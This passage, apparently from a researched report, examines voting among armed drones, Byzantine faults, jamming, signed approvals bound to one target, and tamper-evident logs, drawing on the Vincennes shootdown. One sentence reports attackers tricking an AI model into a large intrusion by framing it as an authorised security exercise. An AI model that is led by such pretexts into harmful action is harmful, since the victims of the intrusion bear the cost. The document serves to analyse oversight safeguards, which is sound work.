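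Human errors may be less alike than machine errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading language models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 between those of human forecasters. This gives some reason to think a person could catch mistakes that another drone would repeat, although the comparison doesn't show how far human errors coincide with machine errors. The person would be less likely to catch those mistakes if she saw only the picture that had misled the drones.

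### One bad input, several votes

Even drones with different software can depend on the same source of information. Drone 1 might send its finding, "launcher at this position", to the other four, whose software then gives more weight to anything launcher-shaped near that spot. If Drone 1 is mistaken, its message could lead all five to agree on a false target.

He and Yu (2026), in *The Illusion of Independent Quorums*, model this problem for software agents that vote on risky changes to computer systems. They count how many separate faults are needed to reach enough voters to approve an action. Under a three-out-of-five rule, a single fault that can reach three voters can be enough, however independent the voters appear. They also prove that adding voters while keeping the same threshold can never increase the number of faults required, because any group of voters that could approve the action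 before can still do so after others join.

In one simulation, all three voters in a group received information from the same corrupted source. The group approved 97.3% of unsafe actions when approval required two votes, and 74.4% when it required all three. Giving the voters different models as well reduced the rate only slightly further, to 72.7%. When each voter had its own source and only one source was corrupted, the group approved 6.7% of unsafe actions if two votes were required and 0.1% if all three were.

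He and Yu chose how often bad input would mislead a voter, so these percentages follow from their assumptions and do not measure any real system. In their comparison, though, unanimity was an excellent safeguard when the voters had separate evidence and a poor one when they shared it. Designers of the five drones should therefore make each one classify the vehicle before it receives the others' findings. The drones would still share sources such as the common library and satellite positioning, which an enemy can falsify for the whole group at once.

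### Faulty and deceptive drones

So far we have assumed that every drone sends the others its actual reading. A damaged drone might send random readings, and an enemy who captured or hacked one could make it send false readings, including different ones to different drones. Suppose drones 1 and 4 classify a vehicle as a launcher, while 2 and 5 classify it as a van. Drone 3, which the enemy controls, sends "launcher" to the first pair and "van" to the second. Under a quorum of three, drone 4 counts three "launcher" readings and attacks, while drone 5 counts three "van" readings and reports that the group rejected the target.

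Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, a name taken from *The Byzantine Generals Problem* by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. In the paper, generals surround a city and must agree on a plan by messenger, but some may be traitors who send conflicting messages. If all messages are oral, the loyal generals can be sure of agreeing only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total.

By the usual formula, a group of n members can tolerate at most f = ⌊(n − 1)/3⌋ faulty ones, rounded down. *Governed Caste Reassignment in Heterogeneous Swarms* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula for groups of robots, along with a quorum of ⌈(n + f + 1)/2⌉, rounded up. For ten units, f is 3 and the quorum is 7.

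The quorum of seven works because any two sets of seven units out of ten share at least four units. At most three of those four can be faulty, so at least one is honest. An honest unit does not support two contradictory results, so the group cannot have one quorum for "launcher" and another for "van". If the three faulty units stay silent, the seven honest ones can still form a quorum.

With five drones, f is 1 and the quorum is 4. Three is too few because two sets of three may have only one drone in common, and that drone could be the one sending false messages. This allowed drone 3 to split the group. With a quorum of four, neither "launcher" nor "van" would have had enough support, and drone 4 would not have attacked.

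An agreement protocol guarantees that the honest units agree, but not that what they agree on is true. A drone counts as honest if it follows the rules for exchanging messages, even when its camera has mistaken a bus for a launcher. If all ten drones carry the same faulty library, seven of them can form a valid quorum to attack the bus. Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov, who designed a widely used protocol of this kind, wrote that their approach "cannot mask a software error that occurs at all replicas", meaning all copies of the program (quoted in the blog post *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, 2015). Qin and colleagues say their signed sensor readings establish "provenance, not physical truth", so signatures do not help with this either.

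A compromised drone also makes mistakes by the other drones more dangerous. Suppose the enemy controls one of the five drones and it always votes to attack. Under the quorum of four, the group accepts a civilian vehicle as a target if at least three of the other four drones are wrong. With independent 5% error rates, the chance is 0.048%, about sixteen times what it would be without the compromised drone. Under a quorum of three, two mistakes are enough, and the chance rises to 1.4%. Unanimity protects best against false votes to attack because all four other drones would have to be wrong too, but it also lets a compromised drone block every attack by voting no.

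In *Swarm Oracle*, Pacheco, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested a related method on twelve real robots, which used cheap cameras to agree on the colour of a landmark. Up to four robots attacked the process by reporting false landmarks, staying silent or physically blocking the others' view. In 160 trials with attackers, the group never reached a wrong agreement. Agreement took much longer with three or four attackers than with one or two, which could be a serious drawback when the target is driving away.

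In 400 longer simulated runs, each with four attackers, the method failed five times because honest robots also made mistakes. Pacheco and colleagues treat four faulty robots out of twelve as the limit, but the classical formula gives three. The group therefore had no margin, and one honest error in the wrong place could make the method fail. The robots started with different camera biases and took their own readings at the landmark, so their errors were probably less alike than those of five identical drones.

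### Jamming and lost links

An enemy can affect the vote without capturing a drone. Castro and Liskov warn in their journal article, *Practical Byzantine Fault Tolerance*, that delaying messages from honest members is generally easier than taking control of an honest member. On the road, a jammer or a hill could delay those messages.

If the rule requires unanimity and counts silence as refusal, the group will miss many launchers even when its radio links are fairly good. Suppose each drone's reading has a 90% chance of getting through, independently of the others. All five drones will recognise the launcher and deliver their readings only 35% of the time. With a quorum of three, the group would still attack 95% of launchers. A jammer that covers the whole road, however, cuts every link and stops the attack under either rule. None of this puts civilians at greater risk from the drones, but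 a force whose attacks were repeatedly blocked by missing readings would probably want to relax the rule.

One way is to leave silent drones out of the count, so that "all agree" can shrink to a single drone.

| Drones still in contact | Civilian vehicle accepted, independent errors | Civilian vehicle accepted, with the 1% shared error | Launcher recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 0.00003% | 1.00% | 59.0% |
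| Four | 0.0006% | 1.00% | 65.6% |
| Three | 0.0125% | 1.01% | 72.9% |
| Two | 0.25% | 1.16% | 81.0% |
| One | 5% | 5% | 90.0% |

If the drones' errors are independent, each lost drone makes a wrongful attack twenty times as likely, and the last remaining drone is 160,000 times as likely as the full group to accept a civilian vehicle. The operator's screen could truthfully show "all units agree" in every row. The recognition rate improves as drones drop out, so a commander who looked only at launchers destroyed might think the group was working better under jamming.

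Leaving silent drones out of the count also helps an enemy who controls one of the others. If the enemy controls drone 3, it could jam drones 1, 2 and 5, leaving only drone 4's vote and drone 3's false one. A single mistake by drone 4 would then make the agreement "unanimous". Castro and Liskov's method avoids this because its results stay consistent even when messages are late. If too many members fall silent, the method waits instead of recalculating the quorum from those that remain. The five drones could likewise always require four votes, even when only three drones can communicate.

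Designers who find that too strict could set a minimum number of drones that must agree before the group may attack. With the shared error in the table, the second drone provides most of the benefit, cutting wrongful acceptance from 5% to 1.16%, while the next three together reduce it only to 1.00%. On these invented rates, two drones would therefore be a reasonable minimum if their software and communications were trustworthy. If one of them might send false reports, the minimum would have to be higher. To get below 1%, the designers would need a drone that does not mistake the crane lorry for a target, perhaps because it carries a different sensor, and a rule that the group may not attack unless that drone accepts the target.

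## How can a human approval be tied to one target and one attack?

However many drones agree, the operator's approval has to reach a machine that may be kilometres away and has no way to clarify an ambiguous approval. A spoken "yes" might be enough for a colleague looking at the same screen, but Drone 5 needs a message that specifies which vehicle she approved, for how long and on what terms, and a way to check that the message came from her.

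### What an approval has to contain

If the system records only "approved, 09:14" and drone 5 hits a bus at 09:17, nobody can tell whether the operator approved an attack on the bus, on a launcher that had been there, or on any launcher along the road.

Civilian robotics offers a partial template. *Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (Haklidir, 2026) proposes that robots in hospitals, homes and factories store a person's consent as a record with six parts: who consented, to which actions, where, between what times, with what exceptions, and whether one robot may pass the consent on to another. Robots may not pass it on unless the person changes that default.

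In his examples, the people who consent are the ones the robots will affect, such as a patient who accepts help from a robot nurse. Nobody in the launcher has consented, so an approval to attack also has to show what entitles the operator to give it. The approval must also identify one vehicle among several, and Haklidir's record has no separate place for that. *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (2026) calls for something else the record lacks, a way for people to see which model, version, data sources and rules shaped the software's output.

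The table fills in such an approval for the five drones, with invented details.

| Part of the approval | On the road | What it settles afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Person and authority | The operator, under her commander's order, which runs until noon | Whether she was entitled to approve an attack |
| Target | Track 17, the long vehicle leaving the trees | Which vehicle she meant |
| Evidence shown | Drone 1's picture from 09:14 and all five scores | What she could have known |
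| Place | The road between the bridge and the quarry | Whether the approval covered a strike in the next village |
| Time limit | 09:18 | Whether the approval was still valid at impact |
| Weapon and units | Drone 5's warhead; drone 4's if drone 5 misses | Whether the right drone attacked, and how often |
| Exceptions | No attack with other people within 50 metres | Whether drone 5 should have turned away |
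| Passing on | Not allowed | Whether another drone could act on the approval |
| Rules and software | Quorum of three, recognition software 3.2, target library of 2 May | How the drones reached the finding that she saw |

The evidence should include whatever counted against the attack. Drone 4's score was only 0.72, and if the operator's screen did not show that score, the record should note the omission. The software version matters because an update may have lowered the quorum, which would make the drones' agreement weaker evidence.

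An operator can fill in every row of the form without giving human confirmation. For example, if she enters "any launcher" as the target, she has given only area authorisation.

### How a digital signature protects it

Anyone who could forge or alter the form could attack in the operator's name. A digital signature prevents this with two linked numbers, called keys. Her private key never leaves a card she carries. The matching public key goes to every drone before launch. It doesn't matter if the enemy learns the public key, because there is no known practical way to work out the private key from it with today's computers.

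When she approves, her equipment reduces the form to a short code called a hash. Changing even one character of the form produces a different hash. The card combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature. Drone 5 calculates the hash of the form it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches that hash. If somebody changed "track 17" to "track 18" on the way, the signature won't match, and drone 5 ignores the message. Drone 1's picture may be too large for a weak radio link, so the form can carry just the picture's hash, which is 32 bytes long with one common method. Anyone who later finds the picture can use that hash to check that it is the one attached to her approval.

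For example, drone 3 might relay drone 1's picture and the five scores to the operator at 09:14, and she might approve the attack 25 seconds later. Her approval would go back through drone 3, which could lose or delay it but couldn't change it without invalidating the signature. Drone 5 would then check that the signature is valid, that the key belongs to someone the commander has authorised to approve this kind of attack, that the form names drone 5, that it is still before 09:18, and that no drone has already used this approval. The last check stops an enemy from recording a genuine approval and sending it again when a different vehicle is on the road.

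Everything is in order, so drone 5 flies towards the vehicle while drone 2 keeps sending the vehicle's position. On arrival, drone 5 compares its own camera view with the description of track 17, checks that nobody else is within 50 metres, and dives at 09:16.

Cryptography can secure every message in this sequence, but it can't confirm that the vehicle below is the one on the form. Drone 5 makes that final comparison by image recognition, and a valid signature doesn't make the drone any less likely to mistake a crane lorry for a launcher.

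The signature proves only that the operator's card signed the form. Somebody else may have been holding the card. An enemy who had taken over her screen could also show her a launcher while the card signed an approval to attack the bus. Some banks deal with the same problem by giving customers a card reader with its own display, which shows the payment they are about to authorise. A similar reader could show the operator the target's position and picture independently of the main screen.

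### When the target moves or changes

A launcher driving at 54 km/h covers 15 metres a second. If drone 2 loses sight of it behind a wood for 30 seconds, it could be up to 450 metres away in either direction, so drone 5 has to search 900 metres of road. After two minutes, the stretch is 3.6 kilometres long. If another long vehicle is on that stretch, drone 5 may choose the wrong one while staying within the place and time on the form. Designers could make the approval lapse when every drone has lost sight of the vehicle for more than, say, five seconds, which would limit the stretch to 150 metres.

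The launcher can also stay where it is while the situation around it changes. *Humanitarian Algorithms* (2014), an early proposal for controlling autonomous weapons, would require the weapon to keep generating and processing coded keys for one specific target until it neutralises the target or aborts. If an override cancels a key in time, the weapon has to wait for a new one. In one example, a missile already flying towards a "man planting a road-side bomb" aborts when it identifies the target as a toddler playing marbles.

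This would be valuable if it worked, but it relies on the missile's software recognising a mistake on which the attack has been based until then. The keys also don't always represent a person's approval, because one of the proposal's rules lets a key trigger a pre-programmed attack.

### The track number in the Vincennes shootdown

When drone 2 takes over tracking a vehicle from drone 1, the group uses a track number to record that both are following the same vehicle. If the software mistakenly gives track number 17 to another vehicle, an approval to attack "track 17" points to that vehicle, and the approval's signature is still valid.

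Something similar may have happened on 3 July 1988, when the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried the Aegis air-defence system and was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. *The Fog of War* (Cox, 2018), an account by the director of the US Navy's history office, describes how the captain, William Rogers, asked his crew about the approaching aircraft by its track number, 4474. They answered correctly that 4474 was descending at 450 knots, but the computer had by then reassigned that number to a US Navy jet descending towards its carrier over the Gulf of Oman. It had given the airliner the number 4131, which came from another American ship, the frigate Sides.

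The Navy's inquiry supports part of this account. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) includes data from the ship's computers showing the airliner, labeled track 4131, climbing steadily until the missiles hit it at 13,500 feet and 383 knots. Yet some 20 to 30 seconds before the captain decided to fire, a crew member reported that it was descending. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his endorsement that the investigators had been unable to reconcile this claim with the data.

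A mix-up of track numbers would explain the report of a descent, but the details don't match perfectly. In the investigation's chronology, the airliner received the number 4131 when the Vincennes's own radar first detected it, before the Sides detected it, though the chronology may use the later number throughout. A mix-up is best treated as "one possible explanation", as it is in *The Vicennes incident*, a Naval Postgraduate School study that used the investigation's unclassified data.

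The inquiry gives firmer evidence of another error of the same kind. Aircraft answer radio interrogations with codes, and the Vincennes briefly picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was sending only a civilian code. According to the US Department of Defense report, the operator had aimed his equipment at the area around the airport, which military aircraft also used, and the equipment did not automatically follow the airliner as it flew on. Crowe thought the military code might have come from a different aircraft. The crew attributed it to the airliner, which was then labelled "F-14".

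Crowe didn't think either error was decisive. He argued that without the F-14 label, the crew would still have had an unidentified aircraft they assumed to be hostile, and the captain had less than five minutes to decide. But Crowe was the most senior officer in the armed forces whose conduct he was judging, and he blamed Iran for most of what happened. Cox adds that Crowe wrongly told the press that the Vincennes was in international waters, and later admitted the mistake.

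Designers of a group of drones can guard against both kinds of error by forbidding the software to reuse a track number during a mission, and by allowing a handover only while both drones can see the vehicle and report matching positions and speeds. Every message about a track should also include its position. If Cox is right, a position would have exposed the mistake on the Vincennes, because aircraft 4474 was over a different body of water.

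### When an approval widens as it passes on

Haklidir is mainly concerned that consent loses its limits as one robot passes a task to another. In one of his examples, a resident tells a robot to keep the house tidy. That robot hands the kitchen to a second robot, which arranges for a third to throw away expired food. Each robot has interpreted its instructions reasonably, but the resident never agreed to have the food thrown away.

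Suppose the designers of the five drones do allow them to pass approvals to one another. The operator approves an attack on one launcher between the bridge and the quarry. Drone 5 runs low on battery and hands the task to drone 4 as "attack launchers on this road".

Haklidir measures such widening with a score:

Scope creep = 1 − |Cₙ ∩ S₀| ÷ |Cₙ|

S₀ is the set of combinations of action, place and time that the operator approved, and Cₙ is the set that the last robot in the chain works from. Suppose the operator approved an attack on one stretch of road during any of four minutes, which makes four combinations. Drone 4 ends up with two stretches and eight minutes, which makes sixteen. The operator approved only four of those sixteen, so the score is 1 − 4/16, or 0.75.

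The combinations don't include the target, which is the most important thing to specify for weapons. If drone 4 attacked a bus on the approved stretch in an approved minute, the attack would fall within the original scope. A military version would have to add the individual vehicle to each combination.

Another of Haklidir's rules suits weapons better. The robot must ask the person again before any action that nobody can undo, whatever the scores are. Drone 4 would then need a new approval before attacking. Waiting for it could make the group miss its chance to hit the launcher, which is presumably why an operator might prefer to name a second drone on the form from the start. Haklidir's framework is for civilian robots, and he has not tested it.

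### When a cancellation doesn't arrive

An operator who sees a school bus pull up beside the launcher will want to withdraw her approval. If the enemy is jamming the link, only the time limit or drone 5's own camera can stop it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) explains that a software agent that hasn't received a cancellation will continue to accept the permission until it expires, so the expiry time determines how long a cancelled permission can remain dangerous.

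A short limit can also make a drone abandon a target that the operator still wants it to hit. Suppose drone 5 needs 90 seconds to reach the launcher. If approvals last two minutes, it can attack without hearing from the operator again, but it will also attack if she cancels just after approving and the cancellation is lost. If approvals last 30 seconds, the approval expires within 30 seconds even if a cancellation is lost, but the drone must receive two renewals on the way. If each renewal independently has a 90% chance of getting through, at least one will fail to arrive in 19% of attacks, and drone 5 will abandon the attack.

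A further problem with groups is that a cancellation may reach only some of the drones. Suppose drone 5 receives it and turns away, but drone 4 does not receive it. The form allows drone 4 to attack if drone 5 misses. Because the launcher is still there, drone 4's software might register a miss and begin the second attempt. To prevent this, designers could require drone 4 to receive a signed report of the miss from drone 5, or a new message from the operator, before it attacks. But if drone 5 failed in the dive and could not report, the launcher would escape.

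### Oktenli's authority check

If the AI that recognises launchers also checks whether it has permission to attack, an enemy who can mislead it about launchers may also be able to mislead it about permission. Oktenli proposed separating the two tasks in a June 2026 article for the Modern War Institute at West Point. He cites a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers convinced an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised security exercise, and it carried out most of an intrusion into roughly thirty organisations.

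Under Oktenli's proposal, a mechanism outside the AI decides whether an action may go ahead, preferably using hardware the AI can't control. Before a high-stakes action, the system waits for a limited time and aborts if it doesn't receive the required authority. The AI may collect more sensor data or change position on its own, but a person must positively approve any strike that risks irreversible harm. His example is a loitering munition attacking near protected civilian infrastructure. Since death is irreversible, the rule should also cover any strike on a vehicle with people inside.

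On drone 5, this could be a separate chip that controls whether the warhead is armed. The AI sends a request to attack, and the chip waits up to twenty seconds for a valid approval. If none arrives, the warhead stays unarmed and the drone turns away. The veto design described earlier also waited twenty seconds, but the attack went ahead if nobody responded.

The chip can check a signature, a clock and perhaps a position, but it can't check what the camera shows unless it has its own recognition software. If the AI wrongly reports that the vehicle ahead is track 17, the chip has to accept this, so a genuine approval for the launcher could still release the warhead over the bus. Oktenli wants the system to refer a decision to a person when trust in its inputs falls, but somebody has to build a component that detects the fall.

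The check therefore protects well against an attack with no approval, but less well against an attack on the wrong target after a genuine approval. An enemy can also prevent attacks by jamming the link. Oktenli accepts that the system should stop when this happens, but a commander who was losing launchers this way might not accept it. His article argues for a requirement and doesn't report any test.

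### The Autonomy Under Law Architecture

Blycha and colleagues propose a much larger system, the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA), to govern AI agents in business and government, and explain how armed forces could use it. The force would first enter each drone in a registry, along with the state of its software and the organisation legally responsible for it. A planner would write the mission plan as an ordinary military order, then pair its paragraphs with rules that a computer can apply. Each rule states a condition, what it permits or forbids, and whom the system must notify. An officer's approval of the plan would also be a cryptographic signature on the rules.

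A gate called a legal interlock then checks each action against the rules before the drone carries it out. It can allow the action, deny it or refer it to a named person. Some of the rules run on a chip inside the drone, so they still apply when the link fails. The drone's authority ends outside the area, time and target class set in the plan.

AULA addresses several of the breaks described above. When one drone passes authority to another, the second can't receive more than the first had. Cancelling a lead drone's authority also cancels the authority of every drone below it, but a drone that is out of contact won't receive the cancellation until the link returns. An unauthorised change to the software can also trigger a cancellation.

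For selected kinds of engagement, the plan can require approval from more than one officer. For example, force may be permitted only if a commander's interlock and a legal officer's separate interlock both allow it. Each interlock supplies part of a digital credential, which works only when enough parts are combined. Blycha and colleagues conclude that one compromised component can't authorise force by itself.

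Each "allow" comes from an officer's interlock, which is software applying rules that somebody wrote earlier, so two allows don't necessarily mean that two people approved the attack. Blycha and colleagues call this "judgment written in advance" and compare it to setting the prices at which to buy and sell shares. The interlocks could allow an attack on a vehicle that neither officer had seen, which would be area authorisation by two people. Human confirmation would require the planner to write a rule that refers every engagement to the officers themselves, which AULA allows.

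AULA differs most clearly from Oktenli's check when the enemy jams the link. If drone 5 needs a live approval, Oktenli's mechanism aborts the attack, while AULA lets it go ahead if the drone's onboard rules already permit it. Blycha and colleagues acknowledge that rules written in advance can omit something that turns out to matter, and the interlock does not restrict anything the rules omit. A rule that covers the type of vehicle, the road and the hour, but not the people standing nearby, would let drone 5 attack the launcher beside the school bus.

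Their only worked military example is a fictional search-and-rescue drone in the mountains, and they leave lethal weapons to a later paper. Neither they nor Oktenli has shown that their proposals work on fielded weapons.

### Approval by several people

Armed forces have long required two people for their most dangerous weapons. In the American Minuteman nuclear missile force, two officers in an underground launch centre compare the code in a launch order with codes from a safe with two locks, one for each officer. If the codes match, they turn their keys at the same time, at positions too far apart for one person to reach both. This counts as one launch vote, and normally a second crew in another launch centre must also vote before the missiles launch.

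Two-person control mainly protects against an officer who is disloyal, unstable or acting under threat. If one officer in 10,000 would launch without a valid order, and officers go wrong independently, only one pair in 100 million would consist of two such officers. The crews check that the order is genuine, but they don't judge the choice of targets, which somebody else made beforehand.

Drone 5 could apply the same principle by requiring valid signatures from two people. They would need separate cards and separate screens, because an enemy who controlled a shared screen could trick both into signing. A second approver makes delay more likely. If each has a 90% chance of answering in time, both will do so in 81% of cases. Accepting signatures from any two of three approvers raises this to 97.2%, and a single rogue or compromised approver still can't authorise an attack.

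None of this helps if everyone receives the same false picture. On 9 November 1979, data from a training exercise entered the live American missile-warning system, and screens at several command centres showed a large Soviet attack. Officers ended the alarm by checking directly with the satellites and radars, which had detected no missiles. More people watching the same screens would not have exposed the error. Oktenli describes a slower version of this danger in his Lieber Institute article. An enemy could gradually distort a group's shared picture over several weeks, while the records remained consistent with one another and every signature on them remained valid.

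The captain of the Vincennes also asked for a second opinion. About three minutes before he fired, his ship told the task force commander that it intended to engage an approaching F-14 unless the aircraft turned away. The commander agreed, provided the ship warned the aircraft first. But he was responding to a report of an F-14, so his agreement did not correct the wrong label.

David Carlson, the captain of the Sides, had separate evidence. His own radar showed the aircraft climbing gradually, and it did not react when he aimed his missile radar at it. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Vincennes case study* reports that the aircraft, track 4131, had not behaved like a combat aircraft. Cox writes that Carlson judged it to be an airliner but didn't pass this on because he assumed that the Vincennes had better information. In the road example, a second approver with a view from another drone might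 notice that the "launcher" is a crane lorry. Under the approval procedure, she should give her judgment before she learns the first approver's decision, and drone 5 should not attack if they disagree.

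## What can the records show after an attack?

Suppose the operator approves an attack on the launcher, and about 90 seconds later drone 5 destroys a bus. Her signed approval shows which vehicle she meant, but it doesn't show how the drone came to attack a different one. To find that out, an investigator needs records from the whole group.

### What an investigator needs from a group

Combined in order of time, the records of this invented attack might look like this.

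| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 09:13:50 | Drones 1, 2, 3 and 5 | Scores of 0.93, 0.88, 0.91 and 0.95 for track 17 |
| 09:13:50 | Drone 4 | Score of 0.72 for track 17 |
| 09:14:00 | Drone 3 | Sends the operator drone 1's picture and all five scores; quorum of three in force |
| 09:14:25 | Operator's console | Signed approval for drone 5 to attack track 17 |
| 09:15:10 | Drone 2 | Loses track 17 behind a wood |
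| 09:15:31 | Drone 2 | Reports finding track 17 again |
| 09:15:33 | Drone 5 | Receives the new position from drone 2 |
| 09:16:00 | Drone 5 | Scores the vehicle ahead at 0.86 and dives |

The mistake probably happened at 09:15:31, when drone 2 assigned the launcher's track number, 17, to the bus. An investigator who had only drone 5's log would see a valid approval for track 17 followed by an attack on track 17, and might conclude that the operator had approved an attack on the bus.

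In his Lieber Institute article, Oktenli wants the record to show not only the final score but also whether the sensors agreed, how probable each finding was, what led to it, when each step happened, and whether the finding shifted back and forth before settling. Drone 5's score of 0.86 might have been the last of four in one second, after 0.79, 0.87 and 0.81. Two of the four were below the 0.85 threshold. An investigator couldn't know that from a log that kept only the last score.

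The drones also have to log both the messages they send and those they receive. If drone 4's log shows that it sent its low score but drone 3's log has no record of receiving it, the operator may never have seen the disagreement. *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) sets a similar requirement for civilian software agents that pass work to one another. The record has to link the person who started the work to every later handover and show which agent combined which results.

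*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) adds that AI agents should log the plans they rejected. For the drones, these would include vehicles they considered attacking but left alone, which would help an investigator judge how selective the group was. It also makes whoever runs the coordinating software responsible for keeping several agents' logs coherent. That responsibility is clear when a ground station is in charge, but a swarm has no centre, so the armed force would have to assign it to someone.

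### How a log exposes a changed entry

Someone who wanted to hide drone 4's disagreement could change its score from 0.72 to 0.92. A hash chain makes such a change detectable by calculating each entry's code from that entry and the previous entry's code.

A toy version can use the five scores as whole numbers. Each new code is the remainder when twice the previous code plus the new score is divided by 97. The first code is 93. The second score is 88, and 2 × 93 + 88 = 274, which leaves a remainder of 80, so the second code is 80.

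| Drone | Score | Code in the original log | Code if drone 4's score becomes 92 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 93 | 93 |
| 2 | 88 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | 91 | 57 | 57 |
| 4 | 72 | 89 | 12 |
| 5 | 95 | 79 | 22 |

An investigator who knows the last code should be 79 recalculates the chain and gets 22, so she can tell that somebody has changed the log. If she also has the original codes, she can see that the change is in drone 4's entry. This toy rule is easy to defeat, because also changing drone 5's score to 55 brings the last code back to 79. Nobody knows a practical way to find such a compensating change with the hash functions that real systems use.

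A Merkle tree combines the codes in pairs. For the first four scores, the same rule gives 80 for drones 1 and 2, and 60 for drones 3 and 4. Combining 80 and 60 gives the Merkle root, 26. To check drone 4's score, an investigator needs the score, the code for drone 3 and the code for the first pair. A score of 72 leads to the root of 26, while a score of 92 leads to 46. She would need only 20 codes to check any entry in a log of a million.

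This would let a military force prove that one entry in its records is genuine without disclosing the rest. But the force would have to add a secret random number to each entry before hashing it. Otherwise, because a score has only about a hundred possible values, an outsider could hash them all and see which one matched.

These methods are well established. *KYA* (2026) dates chained audit logs to 1997 and the use of Merkle trees in them to 2009. The methods also need little computing power. The software in *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026), written for small connected devices, handled more than 130,000 entries a second and used less than 5 MB of memory on 100,000 records.

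A chain doesn't stop someone who controls the whole log from changing drone 4's score and recalculating every later code. The altered log would end in 22 and be consistent. Deleting the last few entries also leaves a valid, shorter chain. These changes can be detected only if someone else already holds the original last code or root. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) points out that Amazon's logging service for cloud computing protects customers' logs in this way but requires customers to trust Amazon, which doesn't help if Amazon is a party to the dispute. An army that keeps both the log and the code has the same problem when it is under investigation.

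The protection also covers only entries made before an attacker took control. After that, a captured drone can add false entries, and the chain will preserve them in the same way as true ones.

### A test with simulated robots

Qin and colleagues combine these methods in a design for groups of robots that change roles while working. Each role permits certain actions. A robot can move to a role with fewer permissions if enough of the other robots endorse the change, but the operator must digitally countersign any request to move to a role with more permissions.

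Each time a robot changes role, the system records the observation that prompted the change, the robot's identity, its old and new roles, the time and the signatures. The sensor that made the observation signs it separately, so a robot can't simply fake a low battery reading. The log is a hash chain, and at intervals the operator signs a Merkle root that covers the new records.

Tests of the design used simulated groups of 10, 50 and 100 robots in a hospital, a factory and a defence patrol. For moves to lower privilege, the safeguards added 3.8, 7.9 and 12.9 milliseconds respectively to the typical delay. An auditor program then checked every record offline, using the operator's public key and a signed list of the robots and their permissions. It rejected a log in which a single byte had changed. The system also refused every test attempt to gain privileges through forgery or a roundabout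 series of role changes. The rules make those attempts impossible, so this result mainly confirms that the program follows its rules.

For a live countersignature, the simulation assumes a typical round trip of 85 milliseconds to the operator's workstation, with no time for her to think. Studying a picture for 25 seconds would take nearly 300 times as long. About 70% of the requests for greater privilege didn't wait for her, because an allowance she had issued beforehand covered them. The log would show her authority for those changes even though she hadn't considered each one.

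Qin and colleagues say the operator must always grant some roles case by case, and they give a weapons-bearing role as an example. But if drone 5 attacked three vehicles in that role, an auditor would find one genuine signature and no record that a human had confirmed any of the vehicles.

Nobody has tested the design on weapons or physical robots. Its signatures prove who made an observation but not whether it was true. A robot that someone has physically tampered with can still act outside the system, and the log may then contain nothing about what it did.

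Each robot keeps its own copy of the log, which would be particularly useful for drones that explode. If drones 1 to 4 each held a copy, drone 5's entries could survive its destruction, provided it had sent them in time. A record becomes final only when enough robots have signed it. In a test with up to 100 separate programs on one computer, one program sent conflicting versions, but the copies kept by all the others still matched.

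### Sealed records under a treaty

In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to check a state's records while the state keeps them. They wrote for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a group of academics that wants to prohibit autonomous weapons. Inspectors can't reliably confirm that a drone has no autonomous mode, because its owner could install one after they leave. Gubrud and Altmann therefore proposed that a treaty body check after an attack whether a person had controlled it.

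The operator's console would store what she saw, the commands she gave, a video of her hands on the controls, and her identity and her commander's. The state would keep this record. A "glass box", a device whose design anyone could examine, would calculate the record's hash and add the time of the attack command. A second glass box on the weapon would record when it fired. The treaty body would periodically collect the hashes, which reveal nothing about the attack. If the body later suspected that a weapon had attacked autonomously, it would ask the state for the full record and check that its hash matched the one collected earlier.

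An army can't rewrite its own log undetected, because it can't change the hash that the treaty body holds. But a matching hash doesn't prove that the record was accurate when the glass box sealed it. A state could feed staged pictures into the console, and their hash would match too. It could also use drones that it had never registered. The paper acknowledges that proving a particular person gave a command is difficult, and claims only that the evidence would be hard to forge.

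The proposal has another gap when weapons act as a group, because it puts glass boxes only on consoles and armed vehicles. In the road example, drone 2 is unarmed, so it wouldn't have one. The sealed records would show a launcher on the operator's screen, her hand on the controls and then drone 5's attack. These records would all match, even though the attack destroyed a bus. To find the mistake, the treaty body would need sealed records from every drone that contributed to the attack.

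*Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?* (Gubrud 2014), a follow-up with Altmann, says that the original paper had "not received wide recognition" and restates the case for checking human control instead of looking for autonomous software. *Verification Is Possible* (Altmann 2024) adds some details. A weapon that destroys itself would send its data to the control station just before the attack, and the station would store the hashes. The treaty body could check randomly chosen attacks or investigate suspicious ones. It would wait until the records no longer mattered to the fighting, perhaps for months but probably not much more than a year.

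That delay might suit a treaty body looking for a pattern of violations. A commander who has to decide whether to launch the same drones tomorrow can't wait that long, so the force would also need its own investigators with immediate access to the records.

Altmann suggests that an attack by more independent sub-swarms than a realistic number of operators could control would be a sign of cheating. But if one operator can control 100 drones, as RUSI's figure suggests, numbers alone are weak evidence. Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, adds that many drones could look coordinated only because somebody had programmed their routes beforehand. He would give more weight to evidence that drones changed their behaviour in response to events.

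Altmann writes that the scheme still needs development and testing, including a systematic study of how states might cheat. He also doesn't know whether states would ever release the original records to the public. The treaty body can use its hash to detect a changed record, but not to recover one that a state withholds or claims to have lost. Partial disclosure can also mislead. With a Merkle tree, an army could prove that the operator's approval was genuine while withholding drone 4's low score. A treaty would therefore have to require states to disclose every entry about the engagement, and specify what inspectors may conclude if some are missing.

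### Clocks and destroyed drones

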